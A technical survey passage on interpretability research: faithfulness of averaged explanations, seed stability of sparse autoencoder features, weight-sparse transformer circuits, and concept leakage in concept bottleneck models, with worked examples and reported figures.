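Averaged explanations and stable lists are popular because they change less than the explanation of a single model. But a faithful explanation has to describe what some model computes. Bensmail proposes a simple check, called panel provenance. If $P$ is the reported list and $T_i$ is the top-50 list of fitted model $i$, it is

$$\operatorname{prov}(P) = \max_i \frac{|P \cap T_i|}{|P|}$$

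or the largest share of the report found in any one model's list. It was 0.82 for the tumour models and 0.46 for the radiation refits.

Even a list of individually reliable genes can fail this check. If every gene on a list is in the top 50 of at least 70% of the models, any two of them must occur together in at least 40%. But there may be no model that contains four such genes together, because each can be missing from 30% of the models and those gaps can cover every model. In the tumour data, however, one model contained all 24 genes selected at the 70% threshold. Averaging did still produce new combinations. For 43 of the 50 simulated analysts, the averaged list combined genes from the strong and weak ends more fully than any model the analyst had fitted.

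An average of fitted models may be closer to the true model than any of them, even if it matches none of them. Suppose half of an analyst's models are $1.95x_1$ and half are $1.95x_2$. Their average, $0.975x_1 + 0.975x_2$, is nearly the true model and has a mean squared error of 1.002, compared with 1.10 for each sparse model. The average is a good description of how the outcome depends on the inputs, but a poor explanation of either sparse model.

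If the analyst then uses the averaged model to make predictions, the average weights explain it exactly, since averaging the weights of linear models is the same as averaging their predictions. The averaged model is less sparse, because it needs both inputs. Ridge regression would have given almost the same weights in one step. Bensmail's simulated analysts instead put each model's explanation on a common scale, averaged the explanations, and never built or tested a model that corresponded to the result.

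Averaging the predictions of a Rashomon set does not always make them more stable. Edelhertz and colleagues tested averaging on models that predict the cause of a death from interviews with relatives, and found that it could stabilise unstable predictions only when the models in the set disagreed enough.

An averaged list can therefore support a claim about what good models tend to use. In the radiation data, more than 22,000 genes were candidates, so a gene that made the top 50 in seven of 20 refits is unlikely to be there by chance, and a biologist might sensibly investigate it. But a doctor who wants to know why one of those refits classified a patient's tumour as resistant needs an explanation of that refit in particular, because at least 27 of the 50 genes on the averaged list would be missing from that refit's top 50.

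## Sparse features extracted from neural networks

The inputs to a regression, such as genes, have names before anyone fits a model, but the inside of a neural network has no ready-made list of named features. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, and any one of them may be high for text on several unrelated subjects. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has activations per token, so the concepts share activations.

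Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features in a neural network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of features from data and rewrites the original network's activations as a sum of a few of them. The original network stays dense, unlike networks whose own weights are mostly zero.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, set out the calculation for the common TopK version. For a vector of activations $x$, it has four steps:

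1. The encoder gives every feature $i$ a strength, $s_i = \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's learned weights and constant.
2. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant $c$, so that $\hat{x} = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i d_i + c$.
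4. The error is $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction.

Suppose $x$ is $(3, 5)$ and there are three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For simplicity, let the encoder weights equal the directions and the constants be zero. The strengths are 3, 5 and 5.8. If $k$ is 1, only the third feature remains, and the reconstruction is $5.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64)$. The squared error is 0.36, about 1% of the sum of squares of $x$.

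Training repeats these steps on perhaps a billion tokens and adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce the average error. An older version, the ReLU autoencoder, skips the second step and instead penalises the total strength, much as the lasso penalises the total weight.

"Sparse" here means that only a few features are active on each token. An autoencoder with 16,384 features and a $k$ of 64 uses only 0.4% of them for any one token, but understanding the whole layer still requires interpreting all 16,384. The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that these settings explained only 89% of the variance in one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

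### Labelling and scoring the features

Learned features come without labels, so researchers show a language model passages in which a feature is active and ask for a short description. The language model then reads new passages and uses the description to predict which ones activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. If half of the passages activate the feature, guessing scores 0.5 on average.

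In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored each feature on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and half of the features scored between 0.62 and 0.80. One of the highest-scoring features activated on adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes".

The score measures legibility because it depends on whether a reader can use the description to predict what the feature will do. But the reader is a language model, and Balagansky and colleagues note that only studies of people could confirm that the scores match human judgement. They found that ordinary TopK autoencoders scored lower with a $k$ of 128 than with a sparser $k$ of 32. They then trained a single autoencoder to reconstruct the activations well at every $k$ up to 128, and its score at 128 was almost the same as at 32.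 Sparseness helped legibility in the ordinary models, but changing the training method had much the same effect.

A feature can get a high score without reflecting anything the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some features still got high scores. They could tell this network from a trained one because few of its features reappeared when they trained the autoencoder again.

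### Stability across random seeds

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If the features it finds are real parts of the network, autoencoders with different seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in early 2025, using the same data in the same order for every seed.

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairs so that their directions are as similar as possible. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never this similar, but the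 threshold still allows matched directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

By this test, only 42% of 32,768 features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% of about 131,000 in Meta's larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, but its partner in the other autoencoder responded to short strings of letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

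Later work found that the result depends heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on a Google model that converts text into 3,072 numbers. They used the same threshold of 0.7 but compared only the decoder directions.

| Features in the dictionary | $k$ | Matched in the other seed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
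| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the dictionary grows, the share of features that match across seeds falls, but their number rises 38-fold. A large dictionary contains thousands of other features that appear with only one seed. Peng and colleagues also found that 73% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, and that common features were more likely than rare ones to match in all five.

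Stability also falls as $k$ rises. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on the smallest Pythia model. They called a feature stable if it had a match in each of two autoencoders trained with different seeds.

| $k$ | Features active often enough to study | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
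| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

The last row describes an autoencoder in which most features had nearly stopped activating. Even among the active features, only about 16% were stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability more precisely by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called features stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. The table includes some of the other autoencoders they trained on that layer.

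| Type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |

Within each type of autoencoder, the sparser ones were more stable but less faithful, because they explained less of the variance. ReLU autoencoders were the most stable and explained the least variance. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

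Studies disagree on whether ReLU autoencoders are more stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found TopK autoencoders more consistent than standard ones, with TopK reaching a consistency of 0.80. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a consistency of only 0.53 for ReLU autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Both figures are average similarities, so they are not comparable with shares of matched features. For example, if 60% of features matched with a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had a similarity of 0.55, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

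### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the unstable features matter by deleting some of them from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Deleting unstable features still barely changed the explained variance and only slightly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while deleting stable features did much more damage.

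Descriptions of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

Although the individual features changed from seed to seed, together they occupied much the same region, or subspace, of the space of activations. The main directions spanned by one seed's unstable features accounted well for another seed's unstable features, just as different pairs of axes can describe every position on the same tabletop. The subspace was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. But the match also held for the leading directions alone.

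To check whether this could explain the instability, they built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 unrelated features in almost every run. They also recovered the plane, but each of the 20 features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This resembles the regression with two overlapping inputs, where the data fixed the sum of the weights but barely constrained the difference between them. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way.

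Matching directions is also an imperfect test of whether two features are the same. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also removing each feature in a pair and comparing the effects on the network's output. In an image model, more pairs passed this test in a later layer than in an earlier one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features, much as two lasso models can make similar predictions from different inputs.

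### Why sparseness can make learned features more stable

Dropping inputs made regression results less stable, but keeping fewer features active in an autoencoder seems to make the features more stable. The difference is that regression selects from fixed inputs, while an autoencoder learns the directions of its features.

Suppose a network's activations have two dimensions and every text is about either cats, with activations $(5, 0)$, or law, with activations $(0, 5)$. The natural features are the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. But we could rotate them and flip one to get $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, and still write the cat activations exactly as $3u + 4v$ and the law activations as $4u - 3v$. The table gives the squared error per text if we ignore the rule that strengths cannot be negative.

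| Features | Both allowed per text | One allowed per text |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0 | 9 |

If each text may use both features, the error is zero for both pairs, and for infinitely many others, so only the random seed would determine which pair the autoencoder finds. If each text may use only one, the rotated pair loses 9 of the 25 units of squared activity, so the natural pair has the lower error. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the same comparison in general terms. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and rotating those directions within their subspace does not change the error. Rotation usually destroys sparseness, so a sparse model can be used to distinguish the rotated directions from the originals.

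Sparseness causes trouble in regression because the data give little basis for choosing between overlapping inputs. The analyst also cannot rotate the inputs without changing the question. In an autoencoder, sparseness helps when different features are active in different texts, because one set of directions then describes the data more sparsely than its rotations do.

Peng and colleagues proved how strong this effect can be under ideal conditions. Suppose the activations for every text are exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a list of $M$, the features do not overlap too much, and the texts cover every combination of $K$ features in enough variety. Then no other list of $M$ features can describe all the texts with $K$ features each, and no list of any length can do it with fewer than $K$. A list with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$ features for some texts.

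They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word is short and useful until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes a second word to say there is no pavement. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the situations vary.

Their most direct evidence comes from autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, trained on five collections of text. For any two collections, 26% to 59% of the features matched. For principal components, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%. Some of the collections overlapped, but this raised the share of matches for both methods. The gap may not be due to sparseness alone, because principal components must also be at right angles to each other, so a change in one forces changes in others.

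### Where this explanation falls short

The argument requires conditions that real networks may not meet. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes one of them using the spark, the size of the smallest group of features in which one direction is a combination of the others. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no two different sets of $k$ features can produce the same activations. The artificial plane fails this condition whenever $k$ is 2 or more, because any three directions in a plane include one that is a combination of the others, so the spark is at most 3. In $n$ dimensions, the spark can never exceed $n + 1$. The small Pythia model has 512 dimensions in each layer, so the condition could hold only for $k$ up to 256.

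According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers do not know whether real autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet such conditions, and the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the best few features even when the dictionary is right. The mathematical guarantees apply to the best possible solution, which training may not find.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) used an artificial test to measure how many known features sparse autoencoders recover. Across 200 runs with 256 known features each, the autoencoders recovered only 215 of 51,200 features (0.42%) at a strict similarity threshold of 0.95. Even with the best settings, they recovered only 3.6%. With those settings, 20 seeds all reached almost the same value of the training objective, so a similar fit across seeds is not evidence that the autoencoders have found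 the right features.

The comparison with regression is also uneven because stability tests of the lasso usually change the data, whereas most tests of autoencoders keep the data and change the seed. The seed hardly matters for the lasso, since a correct algorithm minimizes the objective from any starting point. But training an autoencoder can end at many different local optima, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability they found to this. The experiment with five text collections is closer to the regression tests.

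Some results don't fit the account well. At about the same number of active features, 81% of ReLU features were stable but only 52% of TopK features were, so stability depends on how an autoencoder enforces sparseness as well as how much. Features in crowded regions were also more likely to reappear, and crowding was the best single predictor of whether a feature would. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had closer neighbours about 82% of the time. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the most stable, since features in a crowded region have more room to rotate into each other. One possible reason for the result is that training devotes many features to the concepts that matter most, but they did not test this.

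### Attempts to make features more stable

The best-known remedy for unstable features, the archetypal autoencoder, is disputed. Fel and colleagues proposed it in 2025. It restricts every feature to a weighted average of representative data points, with at most a small adjustment, and they reported that this made features much more stable. They had varied the order of the data and the encoder's starting weights between runs, but every run began with the same decoder directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue in *Ablating Archetypes* that the features agreed across runs mainly because of this shared starting point.

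To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders on an image model and on Pythia 160M, with and without the restriction. The table gives the average distance between matched features, where zero means the features are identical.

| Autoencoder | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
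| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so stability did not require the restriction. In a further experiment with random starts, the distance fell to about 0.17 for ordinary autoencoders but only to 0.35 for archetypal ones. Features can also look alike because they all point partly towards the average activation. Subtracting the average reduced the mean similarity of the starting directions in the language model from 0.36 to almost zero.

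This is good evidence that the restriction is not a source of stability, though it comes from pictures of rabbits and one layer of one language model, without tests across a range of settings. A shared start may still be convenient for comparing two runs feature by feature. But the resulting agreement is not evidence that the features are real, because it was present before training.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes a different remedy. If a token's activations are exactly three times a feature's direction $d_i$, the encoder should output three for that feature. Ignoring constants, this happens only if the feature's encoder weights $w_i$ satisfy $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. Ordinary training doesn't constrain this product, and it ends up near zero for many features. Forcing it to equal one leaves the encoder somewhat less free to rotate separately from the decoder. In the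 paper's tests, this made features more similar across seeds and improved reconstructions. It also reduced the share of features that were never active from about 20% to almost zero in a small ReLU autoencoder.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied the ridge regression penalty to the autoencoder's weights. The share of active features that appeared in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also removed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features when $k$ was 40. The number of shared features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with a smaller dictionary would have learned similar features, which would fit the high match rates that Peng and colleagues found for small dictionaries.

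Gerasimov and colleagues instead trained many autoencoders, pooled their features, removed near-duplicates and initialised a new autoencoder with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable features. This also gives the new autoencoder a favourable start, but one based on features that recurred across independent runs. The drawback is having to train all the original autoencoders first.

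### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers also use features to steer a model, changing what it writes by adding a feature's direction to the activations as it generates text. Adding a "cake" feature, for example, might make the model mention cake. If a feature's description captured what the feature does, features with better scores should be easier to steer with.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 90 autoencoders of five types, trained on three language models at six levels of sparseness. To score steering, another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them gave zero.

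Interpretability and steering had a Kendall's τ of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, this means that in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better. A coin toss would be right in 50%. Comparing only autoencoders that matched in type, sparseness or language model gave an average of 0.25. The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders:

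| Features active per token | Kendall's τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row rests on only 15 autoencoders, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed. Choosing the features with the largest changes improved steering scores by 53% over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. In their outline of the method, they describe this correlation as one between interpretability and the improvement in steering. If so, the more interpretable autoencoders could still have had slightly higher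 final scores, because they started higher and improved by about as much as the others.

The weak link makes sense because the interpretability score concerns when a feature is active, while steering depends on what happens when somebody adds it. A feature can be a reliable sign that a concept is present in the text, yet adding it may not make the model produce that concept.

Jedryszek and Crook found an even weaker link when they compared individual features. In an ordinary autoencoder, the rank correlation between a feature's interpretability score and its steering success was 0.060, which could easily be chance. Their weight penalty raised it to 0.144, which is statistically significant but still too small to help much in choosing a feature. The penalty also raised the steering success rate from 6.3% to 13.0% of attempts. However, they counted only features with a valid description, and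 115 of the 300 they sampled from the penalised autoencoder had none. Counting those 115 as failures lowers the penalised autoencoder's rate to 8.0%.

Besides using these features for steering, researchers use them to detect whether a text has some property, such as containing a false statement. Jedryszek and Crook cite a large study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which detectors built from sparse features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over good detectors built from the original, dense activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, warns that differences in goals and experimental settings make it hard to judge how effective autoencoders are.

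## Neural networks trained to be sparse

A sparse autoencoder explains a dense network without changing it. Researchers can also train a network to be sparse from the start, either by setting most of its weights to zero or by letting only a few of its neurons be active at once. At a given size, both methods make the network's predictions less accurate. A larger network can recover the lost accuracy, but it needs more computation. Concept bottleneck models, which predict from a list of named human concepts, can be sparse and accurate even when the concepts are wrong, which makes their explanations less faithful.

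### Training with most weights at zero

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons process the information at each token. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code so that nearly all their weights would be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's matrices and set the rest to zero. A weight set to zero could become non-zero again if a later step made it large enough, so training determined which connections remained. The networks started dense and became sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

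Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. To measure whether this made the networks easier to understand, the researchers looked for circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of parts that can still perform a given task when every other part is switched off, meaning frozen at its average value over the training data. The parts are single neurons and channels (the individual numbers that layers read and write), and an edge is a non-zero weight between two parts.

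Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm gave every part of the network an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to reduce both the errors and the number of parts left on. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token. The algorithm sometimes left in parts that did nothing useful, so its circuits were not always the smallest possible.

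Circuits in a sparse network had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense network that predicted Python code about equally well. But dense networks may be less tangled than researchers once thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with the models' neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

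### A circuit that closes a string

Python accepts text in either single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One sparse network's circuit for matching them has 12 parts and nine edges. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron has a positive value at an opening mark of either kind. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

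Where the quoted text should end, an attention head (one unit of an attention layer) gives most weight to the token where the detector is high and copies the value of the type neuron from that token to the current one. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely as the next token, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Another circuit closes lists, which need one closing bracket if they are flat and two if they are nested (one list inside another). It estimates the depth by averaging the output of an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far. In a made-up example, a flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the network should wrongly close it with one bracket.

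Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full network makes this mistake on long lists, and found that dense networks of similar ability make it too. They also made the network close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. This is good evidence that the circuit is legible, because the researchers used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

However, the evidence covers only a few circuits. The researchers interpreted three by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The string circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that its main components have. The list circuit's main components have 283 edges, and the researchers thought the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

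### Whether a circuit describes the full network

A circuit that performs a task on its own may not show how the full network performs it. Gao and colleagues checked this by deleting each circuit from the full network, and the network became much worse at the task. So the parts in the circuit matter, but they could still work differently when everything around them is frozen. The procedure also rescales the circuit's outputs after removing the other parts, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this is justified.

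A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant part with its value on some other text, instead of its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass, and the researchers accept that their circuits are not fully faithful. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced their main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the network's true computations.

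This weakens the sixteenfold result, because a small circuit is of little use as an explanation if the network does something else. The evidence for the list circuit is stronger, because errors predicted from it appeared in the full network. A small edge count alone doesn't show that a circuit matches what the network does.

### How many individual weights people can interpret

A circuit explains how a network does one task, but a weight in that circuit may also do other things in the network. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when each weight matters across all the text a network handles. They removed one weight at a time and recorded the passages where the network's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote short rules in code for when the weight matters.

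To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight and then restored it only where the rule applied. In one case, removing a weight raised the average loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" undid the whole increase, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it. A weight passed if the tokens its rule applied to accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the remaining tokens accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens.

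The table shows results for two sparse and two dense networks. The sparse and dense networks trained on stories come from Drori and have the same architecture. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten further texts was clearly high enough.

| Network | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
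| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (a small Pythia model) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the non-zero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so people can account for the great majority of all the weights. This is true, but counting the zero weights makes the result sound better than it is. If a network has a million weights and 99% are zero, only the other 10,000 affect the output. At a rate of 15%, the method explains 1,500 of them and leaves 8,500 unexplained.

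Some of those 8,500 have too little effect to test. This cannot explain every failure, because only about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse networks passed reliably. Other weights may have a clear role that a short rule about neighbouring tokens cannot express. For example, a weight that matters only inside an open string could fail even though researchers understand the string circuit well. The rest may serve several unrelated purposes. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in their networks were still often spread over several parts that also did other jobs, though less than in dense networks.

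The exact rates are also uncertain. They changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same. Even a correct rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does in those cases. The comparison with dense networks covers only single weights, so a dense network could still be understandable in terms of larger units, such as learned features.

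### The cost in accuracy and computation

Gao and colleagues found that among networks with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Increasing the total while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. A larger network has more places to put each non-zero weight, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

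The sparse networks were larger and needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense networks of similar ability, although people usually argue that sparse models need less. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying full blocks of numbers. One common chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second this way and only about 60 trillion in other ways, so scattered zeros save little time. The researchers' training method also calculates updates for every weight, including the zeros.

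They conclude that nobody is likely to train the most capable models this way. One alternative is to use a sparse network to study a dense one. To try this, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense network, with additional layers that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's value for the quote type from double to single and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect.

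Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on children's stories. In each layer of neurons, they kept only the $K$ most active at each token, as a TopK autoencoder does with its features. They varied $K$ and the width of the layers, and found that the loss was roughly

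$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width in multiples of 256 neurons. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss unless the layers become wider. To keep it constant, the width must grow by a factor of

$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents give factors from about 1.9 to 3.0. The comparison with a fully dense network is less favourable, because that network has no limit on active neurons. The table compares the chosen sparse network with two dense ones. The interpretability score is calculated the same way as for autoencoder features, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

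| Network | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse network had to be eight times as wide as the dense one to match its loss. It also does more computation, because it has to calculate the activity of all 8,192 neurons to find the eight most active. But it scores much higher than a network of the same width with no limit on active neurons, so width alone does not explain the improvement.

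Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the full network gave to its predicted word, and the median was 12 neurons. These circuits are small partly because each explains a single prediction and leaves the attention layers intact.

All 35 models used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show whether the same neurons would appear with a different seed. The models were also tiny, with five layers, and the formula may not hold for large ones.

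### Accurate predictions from the wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "black wing" or "red bill", and then predicts the class, such as a bird's species, from those scores alone. The second step is usually linear, so a person can see how much each concept contributed. A sparse version uses only a few concepts for each image.

The explanation is misleading if the scores do not match their names. Suppose the score called "red bill" is high for any bird photographed on water. It would help the model recognise ducks, so training would give it a large weight, and the explanation for classifying a brown-billed bird as a duck would list "red bill" as a reason. This is an example of leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class that their names do not describe.

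Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, measured how often this happens on photographs of 200 bird species, which people had labelled with 312 visible attributes. Some of their models took concept scores from CLIP, which compares the image with the name of each attribute and needs no attribute labels. Others used a predictor trained on the labels. The table shows models that use one of two methods to select concepts, one stricter than the other.

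| Source of concept scores | Concepts used per image | Species correct | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | About 51 | 83.2% | 15% |
| CLIP | About 14 | 76.4% | 18% |
| Predictor trained on labels | About 49 | 80.0% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on labels | About 11 | 77.5% | 54% |

With 11 to 14 concepts per image, the two kinds of model are almost equally sparse and accurate. But only two or three of the roughly 14 concepts that the CLIP-based model assigns to an image are right. For two birds shown in the paper, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, concepts chosen at random would be right 9% to 10% of the time. Concept accuracy is lowest for the model in the table with the highest overall accuracy.

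This failure does not show up in a common measure, the share of all 312 attributes that the model correctly marks as present or absent. The two sparser models score 87% and 90%, but a model that marked every attribute absent would also score about 90%, because most attributes are absent from any one bird.

The labelled predictor makes the concepts more faithful without reducing accuracy at this level of sparseness, but somebody has to label 312 attributes for each of the 5,990 training images, which is about 1.9 million labels. Even with these labels, almost half of the concepts that the sparser model used were wrong.

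Panousis and Marcos asked 50 people to judge from the listed concepts whether a model had classified each of 30 images correctly. People trusted models more when more of the concepts were right (a correlation of 0.94). Trust did not correlate significantly with sparseness or with how often the model identified the species correctly. The p-values imply that the correlations compare only eight models, so they could miss a moderate effect of sparseness.

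### A sparse layer that improved accuracy

Sparseness does not always reduce accuracy. In *CI-CBM*, Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) trained concept bottleneck models that learn new classes in stages, without keeping images from earlier stages. The sparse version used about 2% to 7% of the possible links between concepts and classes, while the dense version could use all of them. The table gives the average accuracy over all stages on two collections of everyday images.

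| Images | Stages | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 5 | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 47.0% | 48.5% |

Javadi and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from learning in stages. Images of the old classes are no longer available, so the model is trained on artificial substitutes, made by shifting data from the most similar new class. A dense layer may fit the peculiarities of these substitutes too closely.

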